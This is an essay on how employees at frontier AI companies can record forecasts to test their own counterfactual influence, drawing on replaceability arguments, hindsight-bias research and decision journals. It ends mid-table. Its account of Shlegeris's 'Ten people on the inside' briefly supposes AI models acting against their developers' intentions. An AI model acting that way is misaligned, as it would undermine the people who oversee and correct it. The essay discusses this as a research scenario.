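# Keeping a record of one's actual counterfactual impact inside an AI lab

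## What claims about working at an AI lab could a record test?

An impact record is a dated file in which an employee writes down what they expect their presence at a company to change, and later notes what happened. It suits people who work at companies building artificial intelligence they consider dangerous, especially frontier AI companies, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that make the most capable models. The record contains forecasts, the reasons behind them, the employee's actions and the outcomes. Each forecast gives the probability that a named event will happen by a named date.

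People who take or keep jobs at AI labs despite their worries tend to offer one of two defences, and often both. The first is replaceability, the claim that somebody else would do the same work with the same results, so refusing it changes nothing. The second is influence from within, the claim that an employee can make the company's decisions safer by working there. Both defences depend on facts about what one person changes, and an employee who keeps a record can check some of those facts against events. A private record can't settle the parts that are moral or that concern the AI industry as a whole.

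### Replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not acted or not held the job. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, a 2015 post by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another, and many of those patients would have lived anyway. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore probably fewer than 100 lives, and it is smaller the easier the surgeon is to replace.

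The same subtraction applies to harm, which explains its appeal to people with doubts about their employer. Todd wrote the post because readers were arguing that if they refused a harmful job someone else would take it, so the harm they did directly didn't matter. Todd admitted that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used the idea to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised for this and for the delay in correcting it.

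Replaceability makes a person's impact smaller than it looks, but by an unknown amount. Todd pointed out that if a job does a great deal of harm, half of that harm is still a great deal. An employer that loses its top candidate for a skilled job may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. If it does hire, it gets someone it ranked lower, and the gap between the two may be large. The replacement would otherwise have done something else with their time, so the effects spread to other organisations.

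A replacement would have done *p* × *r* × *s* of an employee's work, where *p* is the chance that the employer would have filled the post, *r* is the replacement's output as a fraction of the employee's, and *s* is the fraction of the period for which the replacement would have been at work. The employee's counterfactual impact is the rest. Someone who believes employees are replaceable might accept a 90% chance of a hire, a replacement 90% as productive, and a three-month search in the first year. The product is then about 0.61, so about 39% of the direct effect, good or bad, would not have happened that year without the employee.

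The argument therefore rests on three factual claims: that the company would fill the post, that it would do so soon, and that the replacement would be similar. The conclusion can be far wrong even if each claim is nearly true. The argument also assumes that the company has a fixed number of posts. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as signs that they are short of talent, in which case hiring one more capable person would increase the total work done. Evidence on how companies actually replace people would be better than this inference from the labour market. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. Todd's earlier post left more room for inquiry, since it noted that a candidate can ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An employee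 can write down the answer and compare it with what the company does the next time someone on the team leaves.

### Influence from within

The modest version of the second defence appears in the same 80,000 Hours guide. An employee might become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller firm, by discussing risks with colleagues, organising internal complaints or, as a last resort, blowing the whistle or resigning. The guide adds that in many cases such action probably won't make a difference, or could backfire. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described a more ambitious version in *Your Biggest Lever*, the podcast's May 2026 interview with Todd. In this version, companies will build powerful AI regardless unless there is an international treaty, so a few people inside them who care about the right things and can act at critical moments may hold some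 of the most consequential jobs anywhere. Employees have also explained their own reasoning in public. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains a decision to join a company, and *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a resignation note.

For the defence to succeed, several things must hold:

- the people who decide will listen to the employee;
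- they will decide differently as a result;
- the changed decision will last;
- the benefit will exceed the help that the employee gives to risky development by working there.

The steps about listening, deciding and lasting must all succeed, so even moderate probabilities multiply to a small one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that the leadership will properly consider a proposal, a one-in-four chance that it will then adopt the proposal, and an even chance that the new rule will still be in force a year later. The chance of all three is one in sixteen. Even that overstates the researcher's influence if the company might have adopted the rule unprompted. The without-me estimate is the probability the researcher gives to the same outcome if they do nothing or are not there. Expected impact is the difference between the two probabilities.

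People who know the field well disagree widely about such quantities. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris imagined a rushed AI company whose leadership pays lip service to AI risk, and ten employees there who are seriously worried that its models will act against their developers' intentions. The ten have little political capital, and they keep their jobs because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone. Shlegeris thought they could still reduce the danger substantially if they were thoughtful about it, and sometimes pictured them with 3% of the company's computing power.

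Commenters debated the 3% figure. One who had argued for it explained that they had adjusted upward from headcount. Ten people among roughly 1,000 researchers is 1%, and the team could get more because many of its requests would make sense to the company on other grounds. Another, addressed in a reply as Rohin, started from the same 1% but adjusted downward to perhaps 0.3%, because the ten are not a compute-hungry team and the company presumably values their work less than its other researchers' work. A third thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised, and then failed to deliver, to its superalignment team, a group working on the control of very advanced AI.

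OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had at the time, spread over four years. If a company's compute has since grown tenfold, 20% of the old total is 2% of the new one. Anyone forecasting a "share of compute" therefore has to specify which total they mean and its date.

The estimates of 0.3% and 3% differ by a factor of ten, and a company's own usage figures would settle the question. Nobody in the exchange cited any, and they reasoned instead from headcounts and experience at particular firms. An employee on a real team of this kind could do better within a year by writing down an expected share and then comparing it with the actual one.

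Rohin thought useful work was possible even with 0.3% of the compute, but had more doubt that the ten people could get anything adopted. Rohin argued that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's workflow undisturbed, so almost every measure needs the cooperation of people who did not ask for it. Someone replied that this view came from too much experience of Google, with its complicated production systems. Rohin accepted that experience of Google might have influenced a related claim, that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, but was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI staff would agree with it than disagree. Rohin also thought that a well-chosen group of ten might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not achieve much. One commenter said the company might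 shut the group out altogether by restricting access to information, no longer hiring people with such concerns, or moving the important work to a small trusted circle.

An employee can check most of these claims from the inside. They can predict whether a named team will agree to a change that takes up its time, or whether they themselves will still be in the meetings where such changes come up. The answers would apply to one person at one company, and so does the decision that person has to make.

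### Activity, contribution and counterfactual impact

Suppose a safety researcher writes six memos in a year, and the company adopts a measure that one of them recommended. Writing the memos is activity. If that memo helped bring about the measure, along with a competitor's example and a letter from a regulator, it was a contribution. It had counterfactual impact only if the company would have decided differently, later or less well without it.

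A person can contribute to an outcome without having any counterfactual impact on it. Suppose five employees object to a launch and the leadership stops it, but would have done so if any three of them had objected. All five contributed, but the launch would still have been stopped if any one of them had stayed silent, so each person's counterfactual impact is zero, although the group's is the whole result. If the leadership would have yielded only to all five, each of them can truthfully say that the launch would have gone ahead without them, and adding up their claims gives five stopped launches instead of one. So colleagues cannot add their impacts together, and someone with a low individual impact may still have belonged to a group that mattered a great deal.

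Public claims about employee influence usually cover what employees contributed, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page by 80,000 Hours partly for staff at frontier companies, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and refers to dozens of people who have used it. It names three cases from OpenAI. In one, employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, "prompting meaningful clarifications and commitments". This is a causal claim, but 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate what OpenAI would have conceded anyway, for example under pressure from the press. The other cases are Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Both cases concern what people did after leaving, so they may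 be good evidence that a job at a frontier company leads to useful work later, but they are not evidence of influence from within.

### Premises that no record can test

If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot that person a moment earlier, even though the victim would have died anyway and the counterfactual harm is close to zero. Todd used this case in 2015 to show why replaceability does not excuse harm on most moral theories outside consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. A better estimate of *p* × *r* × *s* is no use to someone who believes that building dangerous AI is wrong in this way. The current 80,000 Hours guide similarly concedes that there is a strong common-sense case for not doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done either way.

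A record could test part of the premise that benefits exceed the help given to risky development. An employee can predict whether their safety work will end up in a commercial product, and whether it will make that product more attractive. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. This method made models easier to control and has arguably sped up the whole field. But to compare the benefits with the harms, the employee must also decide how much lost time matters relative to reduced risk, and estimate how likely catastrophe is. Todd told Labenz that much of the disagreement about working at these companies comes down to that probability. It is a question of fact, but a few years of forecasts about one's own meetings and memos will not change an estimate of it much.

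Much of the autumn 2026 dispute over whether worried staff should quit was about premises of this sort. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for a position he rejects: that safety-minded companies and countries should stop building even if others race on, and that safety-minded employees should resign whatever their role and however their employer compares with its rivals. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarised Alexander as holding that SURA makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: that making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to raise awareness and bring about a pause. Mowshowitz denied that the case for SURA depends on them. An individual's forecasts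 could test only the assumption about resignations, since a person about to leave could predict what coverage or official response will follow. Whether racing is wrong is a moral question, and the other two assumptions are about the technology and the industry.

Alexander's fallback, if a global pause fails, is for the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts in practice to the same plan as open nationalism about AI, which is that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. The fallback applies the replaceability argument to companies instead of employees. If the careful company stops, the argument goes, a careless one will do the job. Evidence about how replaceable one employee is doesn't establish how replaceable the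 company is. An engineer may be very hard to replace at a company whose rivals would overtake it within months, and the reverse is also possible.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

In September 2026, the 80,000 Hours guide to working at a frontier AI company still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It says some roles in safety research, security and governance may be among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It says the great majority of other jobs, from research on more capable models to marketing and sales, mainly speed up development, and recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to be enthusiastic about its success. Wanting to change a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, according to the guide, though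 it can be a bonus. The guide advises those who join to keep friends and savings outside the company, watch for changes in their role, and be ready to quit.

This advice rests on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts, so it is informed opinion about impact rather than a measurement of it. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

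More recently, in a May 2026 interview given as a rewritten edition of the *80,000 Hours* book came out, Todd gave the same short answer but was more pointed about the people involved. Todd said that most people cannot keep working at a company whose mission they reject, and tend to last only a couple of years. Anyone who concludes that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing and highly paid company should, in Todd's view, question their motives and have a concrete strategy that explains why the work has to happen there. The 2026 page for frontier staff, which describes their influence as rare and perhaps fleeting, sounds more hopeful than either, but it addresses people who already have the job. An employee may have good reason to use their influence even if the prospect of it would have been a poor reason to apply. Todd suggested that people unsure whether they would hold to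 their values under pressure find close friends who are willing to criticise them, and give those friends a written commitment saying what they will do if certain things happen. Without one, Todd said, a person's standards can easily slide over time.

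## Why is memory a poor guide to one's own influence?

To assess their influence over a year without a record, an employee must recall what they expected to happen, what they believed at the start and how much of the work was theirs, and then judge how things would have gone without them. Researchers have found that people make errors at each step, some of which would lead an employee to overrate their influence and others to underrate it.

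### Remembered forecasts

In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked Israeli students to give probabilities for fifteen possible results of the visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They also collected forecasts for Nixon's trip to the Soviet Union that May. After each trip, without warning, they asked the students to write down the probabilities they had originally given or, if they had forgotten them, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

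Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* that about three-quarters of the students they studied generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Delay seemed to make the first error more common. It affected 84% of students who answered three to six months after their forecasts, compared with 67% of those who answered after two weeks, though that difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

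The errors could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers for events that students believed had happened. On that line, the remembered probability is 54 percentage points plus 0.37 times the original, so a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61%. This figure is rough because some points on the line are based on very few answers.

The students' original probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened, except for unlikely events. By the students' own reckoning, 10% of the events to which they had given a 0% chance took place. Yet they later recalled very few cases in which something they had rated below 30% went on to happen. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people who forget their surprises have little reason to forecast differently next time.

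Suppose a researcher at an AI lab thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will delay a launch, and it does. A year later, the researcher may remember thinking the delay was more likely than not. They will then overrate how well they understand the company's decisions, and may plan the next year's efforts around that understanding.

Hindsight bias is the tendency for a known outcome to look as if it had been predictable, and recent attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three replications of an experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed, including one from 2025. Participants in that experiment said what they would have predicted but had made no actual forecasts, so the failures don't directly test memory for one's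 own forecasts. A 1977 study by Fischhoff, which Blank et al. describe in a review of the field, provides better evidence on memory. People who had learned the answer to a factual question, such as where the story of Aladdin comes from, showed similar distortions when they recalled how confident they had been.

### Remembered beliefs

People also misremember what they used to think. In 1973 the psychologists Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their views on bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration, then put them in small discussion groups with others who agreed with them. One member of each group, secretly working for the experimenters, argued strongly for the opposite side. The students tended to move towards that view. Afterwards they recalled their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to the answers they had first given.

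Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, describe that experiment and report two of their own. They asked American undergraduates to rate, on a nine-point scale, the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back those with clear opinions either way, 128 in the first experiment and 117 in the second. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words arguing one side, rated the claim again and tried to recall their first rating.

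Wolfe and Williams scored answers so that low numbers meant a firm opinion and higher numbers a weaker or reversed one. In the first experiment, students whose text contradicted their opinion moved 1.8 points on average, from 2.2 to 4.0, but they remembered starting at 3.6, a change of 0.4. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

Ordinary forgetting accounts for part of this error. The students started near the ends of the scale, so forgetting would tend to pull their recollections towards the middle. Students who read a text they agreed with also misremembered their first answer, by about 0.4 points in each experiment. Subtracting that leaves an error of about 0.9 points among those who read the opposing text. How well the students remembered the text made no clear difference to the error. However, Wolfe and Williams chose a subject on which they expected students to be relatively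 uncommitted, so someone who has worried about AI for ten years may remember their old views better.

For an employee who hopes to change a company from within, this kind of error can hide who changed whom. Suppose someone joins an AI lab that tests each new model for one month before release, and believes it should test for six. A year later, the employee and the company both favour two months. The employee has moved by four months and the company by one. But if the employee remembers having wanted about three months all along, they will conclude that the two sides met halfway.

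The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their present one and then asking whether they are likely to have changed. If Ross was right, employees who think of themselves as steady are the least likely to notice that they have drifted. The same process could lead someone who leaves in disgust to falsely remember having had grave doubts from the first week.

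### Shares of joint work

Almost everything a company decides is joint work, and people tend to overestimate their own share of it. In 1979 Ross and Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much each contributed to activities such as shopping and child care. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports that the two spouses' estimates added up to 103% on average. The excess is small, but it also appeared for unflattering things such as starting arguments and making a mess, which suggests that vanity was not the main cause. People notice and remember their own actions more easily than other people's. An AI lab employee might therefore exaggerate their part in a dangerous project as well as in a safety measure.

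When group members each estimate their share of the work, their estimates add up to more in larger groups. For *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) asked researchers who had written psychology articles in groups of three to six how much of the work each had done. The answers added up to 140% on average, according to Schroeder. The true shares were unknown, and people who write in large teams may differ from those who write in small ones. To remove both problems, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six and counted how many times each person could squeeze a handgrip in a minute. The three-person teams claimed 104% of the squeezes and the six-person teams claimed 114%. In six-person teams whose members estimated only their own share, the total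 was 122.8%, so the average member claimed about 20% of the work, when the true average was 17%.

In another experiment, 1,962 people recruited online recalled real groups they had belonged to. When members of large groups estimated only their own contribution, their estimates implied a group total of nearly 236%. This experiment is closer to an employee's situation because it concerns real work recalled later, but it is weaker evidence because people may more readily recall groups in which they really did a lot.

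A decision about whether to release a model can involve dozens of people, many of whom never meet. A safety researcher will remember their own memo and the meeting where they spoke, but may not know that a lawyer raised the same problem a week earlier. Groups may overestimate their contributions more when they include someone who doesn't do the work directly. Schroeder reports an experiment in which groups of three workers claimed about 110% of the credit between them, while groups of two workers and a manager claimed 120%. Many employees who hope to influence their company are in a position similar to the manager's, because they advise on work that others carry out.

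If people's estimates of their shares of the work add up to more than 100%, at least one estimate is too high. Their counterfactual impacts, however, can correctly add up to more than 100%, as with the five objectors to a launch. An employee who claims to have done a tenth of the work and had a decisive effect may be right about both. But someone who overlooks most of the other contributors will probably also underestimate what those people would have achieved without their help.

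Thinking about other people's contributions reduces the bias. In Schroeder, Caruso and Epley's *Many hands make overlooked work*, business students claimed more responsibility as their study groups grew, but claimed less if they considered the other members first. According to Schroeder, just listing the other members' names made a difference, even when the students didn't estimate how much those people had done. However, Caruso and colleagues found that members who had contributed a lot became less satisfied, and less interested in working with the group again, after considering everyone else's part.

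### Felt and measured effects

Even someone who remembers the year accurately has to estimate what would have happened without them. A randomised trial in early 2025 showed how badly people can make such estimates about their own daily work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most lasting an hour or two, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

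The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At those rates, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down, and doing the work barely changed their estimate. Each developer could see how long a task took, but never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Outside experts also expected AI to speed the developers up, so the error was not limited to people judging themselves.

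The speed result from METR's first trial is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

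In a later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people worked for eight hours on speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the company's older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot tested one model against another, so its result can't be compared directly with the 2025 slowdown, but it makes that slowdown a poor guide to current tools.

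Faster tools do not show that people have become better at judging the tools' effect. In a report on its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) said it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had collected both people's own estimates and experimental measurements of the same effect. The evidence for a gap of about 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 people. METR (2025) put more weight on the gap than on the slowdown, calling "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust simplified takeaway than "AI slows down developers".

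In the same survey, METR asked in several ways how much more valuable AI had made people's work. For example, it asked how long they would have taken to produce the same value without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. An employee who asks "what would have happened without me?" could get a similarly wide range of answers by rephrasing the question. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

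An employee's influence is harder to judge than a developer's speed. The developers had many similar tasks, and METR could time them. Someone trying to make a company more careful may have three or four real chances in a year, all different, and can't stay home at random to test what the company would do without them.

### Ways of underrating one's influence

An employee who claims to have made a difference may not be exaggerating. The figures are averages, and we can't tell from a team's total of 114% which members claimed too much or whether any claimed too little. People also sometimes underrate their effect on others. The psychologists Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake reported in 2008 that people underestimated, by as much as half, how likely others were to agree to a direct request for help. Those asking thought about how much trouble the favour would be and gave too little weight to how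 awkward it is to refuse. An employee who never asks a manager for another week of testing, because they are sure the answer would be no, may be making this mistake. But a small favour is much easier to grant than a change in company policy, and someone who agrees in conversation may never act on it.

Hindsight bias can also make people too modest. Suppose a researcher thinks that a new safety rule has a 10% chance of adoption if they do nothing and a 30% chance if they campaign for it. They campaign, and the company adopts it. If the researcher later remembers putting the chance without a campaign at 60%, they may conclude that the campaign hardly mattered. Fischhoff and Beyth did not test how well people remember their estimates of what would happen without their own actions, but there is no obvious reason why people should remember these better than other forecasts.

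Colleagues may not correct a researcher's mistaken memory of their own influence. If people who change their minds remember only part of the change, as Wolfe and Williams found, an executive whom the researcher persuaded may sincerely say that they had always leaned that way. The executive is the best available witness, and their account implies that the researcher had no effect.

Knowing about these biases may help, but it is hard to tell how much to adjust an estimate for them. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leaned weakly towards the explanation that this knowledge had made their answers more accurate. It also allowed that the employees might have overcorrected, or that AI was less useful for their kind of work.

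## What should be written down, and when?

An employee who writes down what they expect to happen does not have to rely on their memory of that expectation later. Writers on management and investing have recommended this habit for decades. Researchers have tested parts of it, and their results are relevant to what the record should contain and how often the employee should open it.

### The decision journal

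In *Managing Oneself*, the management writer Peter Drucker (2005) told readers to write down the result they expected from every important decision and compare it with what had happened nine or 12 months later. He called this feedback analysis. He used it to find out what he was good at, and was surprised to learn that he understood engineers and accountants better than generalists. In an example closer to a safety researcher's situation, a planner whose beautiful plans keep failing may learn from the comparison that he never follows them through.

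Drucker attributed the method to an obscure German theologian of the fourteenth century. He also thought it explained why the Calvinist church and the Jesuit order came to dominate Europe within 30 years, which is hard to believe. In the same article, first published in a 1999 book, he wrote that he had practised the method for 15 to 20 years. In a passage quoted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, he said 50 years. He died in 2005, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

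Investors call this habit keeping a decision journal. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin*, the investment strategist recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what one thing would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman's answer was to buy a very cheap notebook and, at each important decision, write down what the investor expects to happen and why. (The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping a decision journal* attributes nearly the same words to Kahneman, but they appear to be Mauboussin's retelling.) Mauboussin stressed the "why" because a share can go up for reasons other than the buyer's. Similarly, an employee could wrongly credit their own efforts for a safety rule that the company adopted to satisfy a regulator.

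The template in Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* covers more, including the alternatives the writer rejected, a probability for each possible outcome, and the writer's physical and mental state. It also warns that vague words let people wriggle out of their decisions later.

### Evidence that recording helps

There seems to be no randomised trial of decision journals. No trial is needed to show that people can use a dated entry to check what they predicted, even if they now remember it differently. But the claim that keeping a journal improves a person's judgement needs evidence, which so far is indirect.

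*Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) reports the nearest trial, which had a discouraging result. Participants faced a real decision and would know within six months how it had turned out. Some used a computer program that prompted them to think of more options, warned them about biases and calculated the expected value of each choice. The others only named their decision and their preferred option. Among the 194 people who answered the follow-up, those who had used the program were less happy with their decisions. They scored 2.0 on a measure of satisfaction minus regret, against 2.38 for the others, although the program had raised their confidence that they were choosing the best option from 70% to 77%. About half of those who had made a decision never reported back, and the trial measured happiness instead of accuracy. The program also didn't ask people to compare their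 predictions with events, which is the main point of a journal. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that structured thinking on paper must help.

Researchers have much more evidence about monitoring progress towards a goal. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants, most of whom had health goals such as losing weight or controlling their blood pressure. In each experiment, researchers randomly chose some people to receive help or encouragement to monitor their progress. On average, those people did 0.40 standard deviations better than the comparison group, which puts a typical one of them ahead of about 66% of that group. A statistical correction for unpublished studies cut the effect to 0.19 standard deviations, which would put them ahead of about 58%, but Harkin and colleagues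 thought the correction was probably too severe.

Several of their comparisons are useful for designing a record. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their progress (0.43) than when they didn't (0.29), and larger when they reported the information to someone (0.47) than when they kept it to themselves (0.19). Monitoring behaviour changed behaviour and monitoring outcomes improved outcomes, but neither kind of monitoring reliably affected the other measure. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences may explain part of them. They suggest that an employee should record both attempts and results, and tell somebody about them.

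However, Harkin and colleagues measured whether people reached their goals, not whether they judged their progress accurately. Keeping a record might make an employee more influential, for instance by reminding them to return to a forgotten proposal. That would be welcome, but a year with a record may then not be typical of the years without one.

The best evidence on judgement comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, describe how one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to training that took less than an hour. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters had Brier scores between 6% and 12% better than the untrained ones. (A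 Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes.)

Experience alone did not have the same benefit. In the second year, untrained forecasters with a year's experience scored the same on average as untrained newcomers. Forecasters who revised their predictions more often tended to be more accurate. Trained forecasters also tended to be more accurate when they reasoned from a comparison class, starting from how often similar events had happened before. But they chose when to do this, so they may have done it mostly on easier questions.

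The training also halved overconfidence, and the improvement lasted into the following year, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025). But the same review describes a study in which calibration training made underconfident intelligence analysts even less confident on some tasks. A general warning about overconfidence could therefore lead an employee who already underrates their influence to underrate it further.

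Scoring forecasts may achieve little on its own. Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) found that feedback on performance made people less overconfident but no better at telling likely answers from unlikely ones. Martin and Mandel's *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025) found no improvement even in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, in two larger experiments with 610 and 871 participants. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) adds that trainers often need 100 or more judgements to estimate how far one person's probabilities are off, which would take a decade or more for someone who makes ten forecasts a year.

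The speed of feedback matters too. The Behavioural Insights Team contrasts American weather forecasters, who were almost perfectly calibrated and learned within hours whether they were right, with nine doctors diagnosing pneumonia, who were right only about 20% of the time when they felt 80% sure. An employee trying to change company policy gets feedback more like the doctors'. They can partly compensate by adding small forecasts that come due within days, such as whether a manager will reply by Friday. A hundred of these would show whether events the employee considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, although someone who predicts replies well may still predict policy badly.

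### The parts of the record

The record needs five kinds of entry.

| Entry | When to write it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Before accepting the job or, failing that, today | Reasons for taking the job, views on specific policies, alternatives turned down, what the employer would do without the applicant |
| Forecast | At the start, and before each serious attempt to change something | Event, due date, probability, without-me estimate, resolution criterion, reasons |
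| Attempt | Within a week | What the employee asked for, whom they asked, the answer, who else was pushing for it, hours spent |
| Contribution to capabilities | Monthly | Work that made models more powerful or easier to sell, and who used it |
| Review | Every three months, with a full review after a year | Outcomes, revised probabilities, new forecasts |

The best time to write down the starting position is before accepting an offer, when the applicant doesn't yet have a salary and colleagues to defend. It should be specific enough to show a later change of mind, such as "the company should test each model for six months" rather than "testing matters." Someone who already works at the company should write down what they think now, under today's date. They should not try to reconstruct what they thought when they joined, because old emails and messages are better evidence of that.

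Staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) use a simple form to record forecasts when they recommend a grant. They enter a probability, an event and a date, and later score the forecast as true, false or not assessed, with room for comments. The date should be an actual date, not "in one year". *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions this way. Of the 858 they had gone back to, they marked 115 as not assessed. Unclear wording may account for some of these, so it is worth adding a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

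Some of the predictions Prieto quotes would be hard to score. One gives a 60% chance that an organisation will hire analysts and support staff within three months, and also several more senior people within six to nine months. If only the analysts and support staff are hired, the prediction is half right, so it would have been better as two predictions. Another makes a vague subject possible to score by giving a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. An employee can do the same for the quality of a safety plan, for example, as long as they name the judge in advance.

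A forecast about influence should describe the event without its cause. "The company will publish its test results" is easier to score than "I will persuade the company to publish its test results", because scoring the second requires deciding who persuaded whom. The without-me estimate covers the employee's influence separately, by giving the probability that the event would happen without them. The employee must write this estimate at the same time as the forecast, since hindsight can distort both, and should say what "without me" means. For a single proposal, it usually means that the employee stays in the job but does nothing about the proposal. For the decision to hold the job at all, it means that somebody else has the post, or nobody does. If the employee changes their mind during the year, they should add a new dated probability and keep the old one.

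The log of attempts must include the failures. An employee who remembers four successes may have tried five times or forty, and those are very different records. Ideas the employee didn't raise because they expected a refusal are also worth recording, since that expectation may have been wrong. Writing down who else was working for the same change guards against the habit of overlooking their contributions.

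Contributions to capabilities belong in the same file because safety work is often useful for capabilities too. A researcher who discovers that a model fails at long tasks has found a danger sign for later models, but has also told the people who train them what to fix. The researcher may not know at the time whether the benefit outweighs the harm, but can still write down what they handed over, to whom, and how many hours they spent on it.

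Reviews need fixed dates because people put them off. When Prieto counted, Open Philanthropy staff had not yet scored 487 (36%) of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, mainly because they usually waited until a grant came up for renewal. Prieto cautioned that the unscored predictions might differ from the scored ones, which would bias any conclusion based only on the latter. An employee may also delay a review to avoid seeing the results. Harkin and colleagues call people's tendency to avoid information about their progress "the ostrich problem", and a review is probably most tempting to skip after a bad year. It helps to put the dates in a calendar on the first day and to ask a friend to expect the results.

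Open Philanthropy staff usually scored their own predictions, and Prieto warned that they might unconsciously settle doubtful cases in their own favour. A careful employee will ask someone else to do the scoring, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Three hopes rewritten

People who join AI labs often have hopes that no event could contradict. The table shows how an employee might turn three such hopes into forecasts.

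| Hope | Forecast | Probability | Without me |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll improve the safety culture." | Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the teams that train models will report at least ten safety problems on the internal incident form. They reported four in the previous six months. | 40% | 30% |
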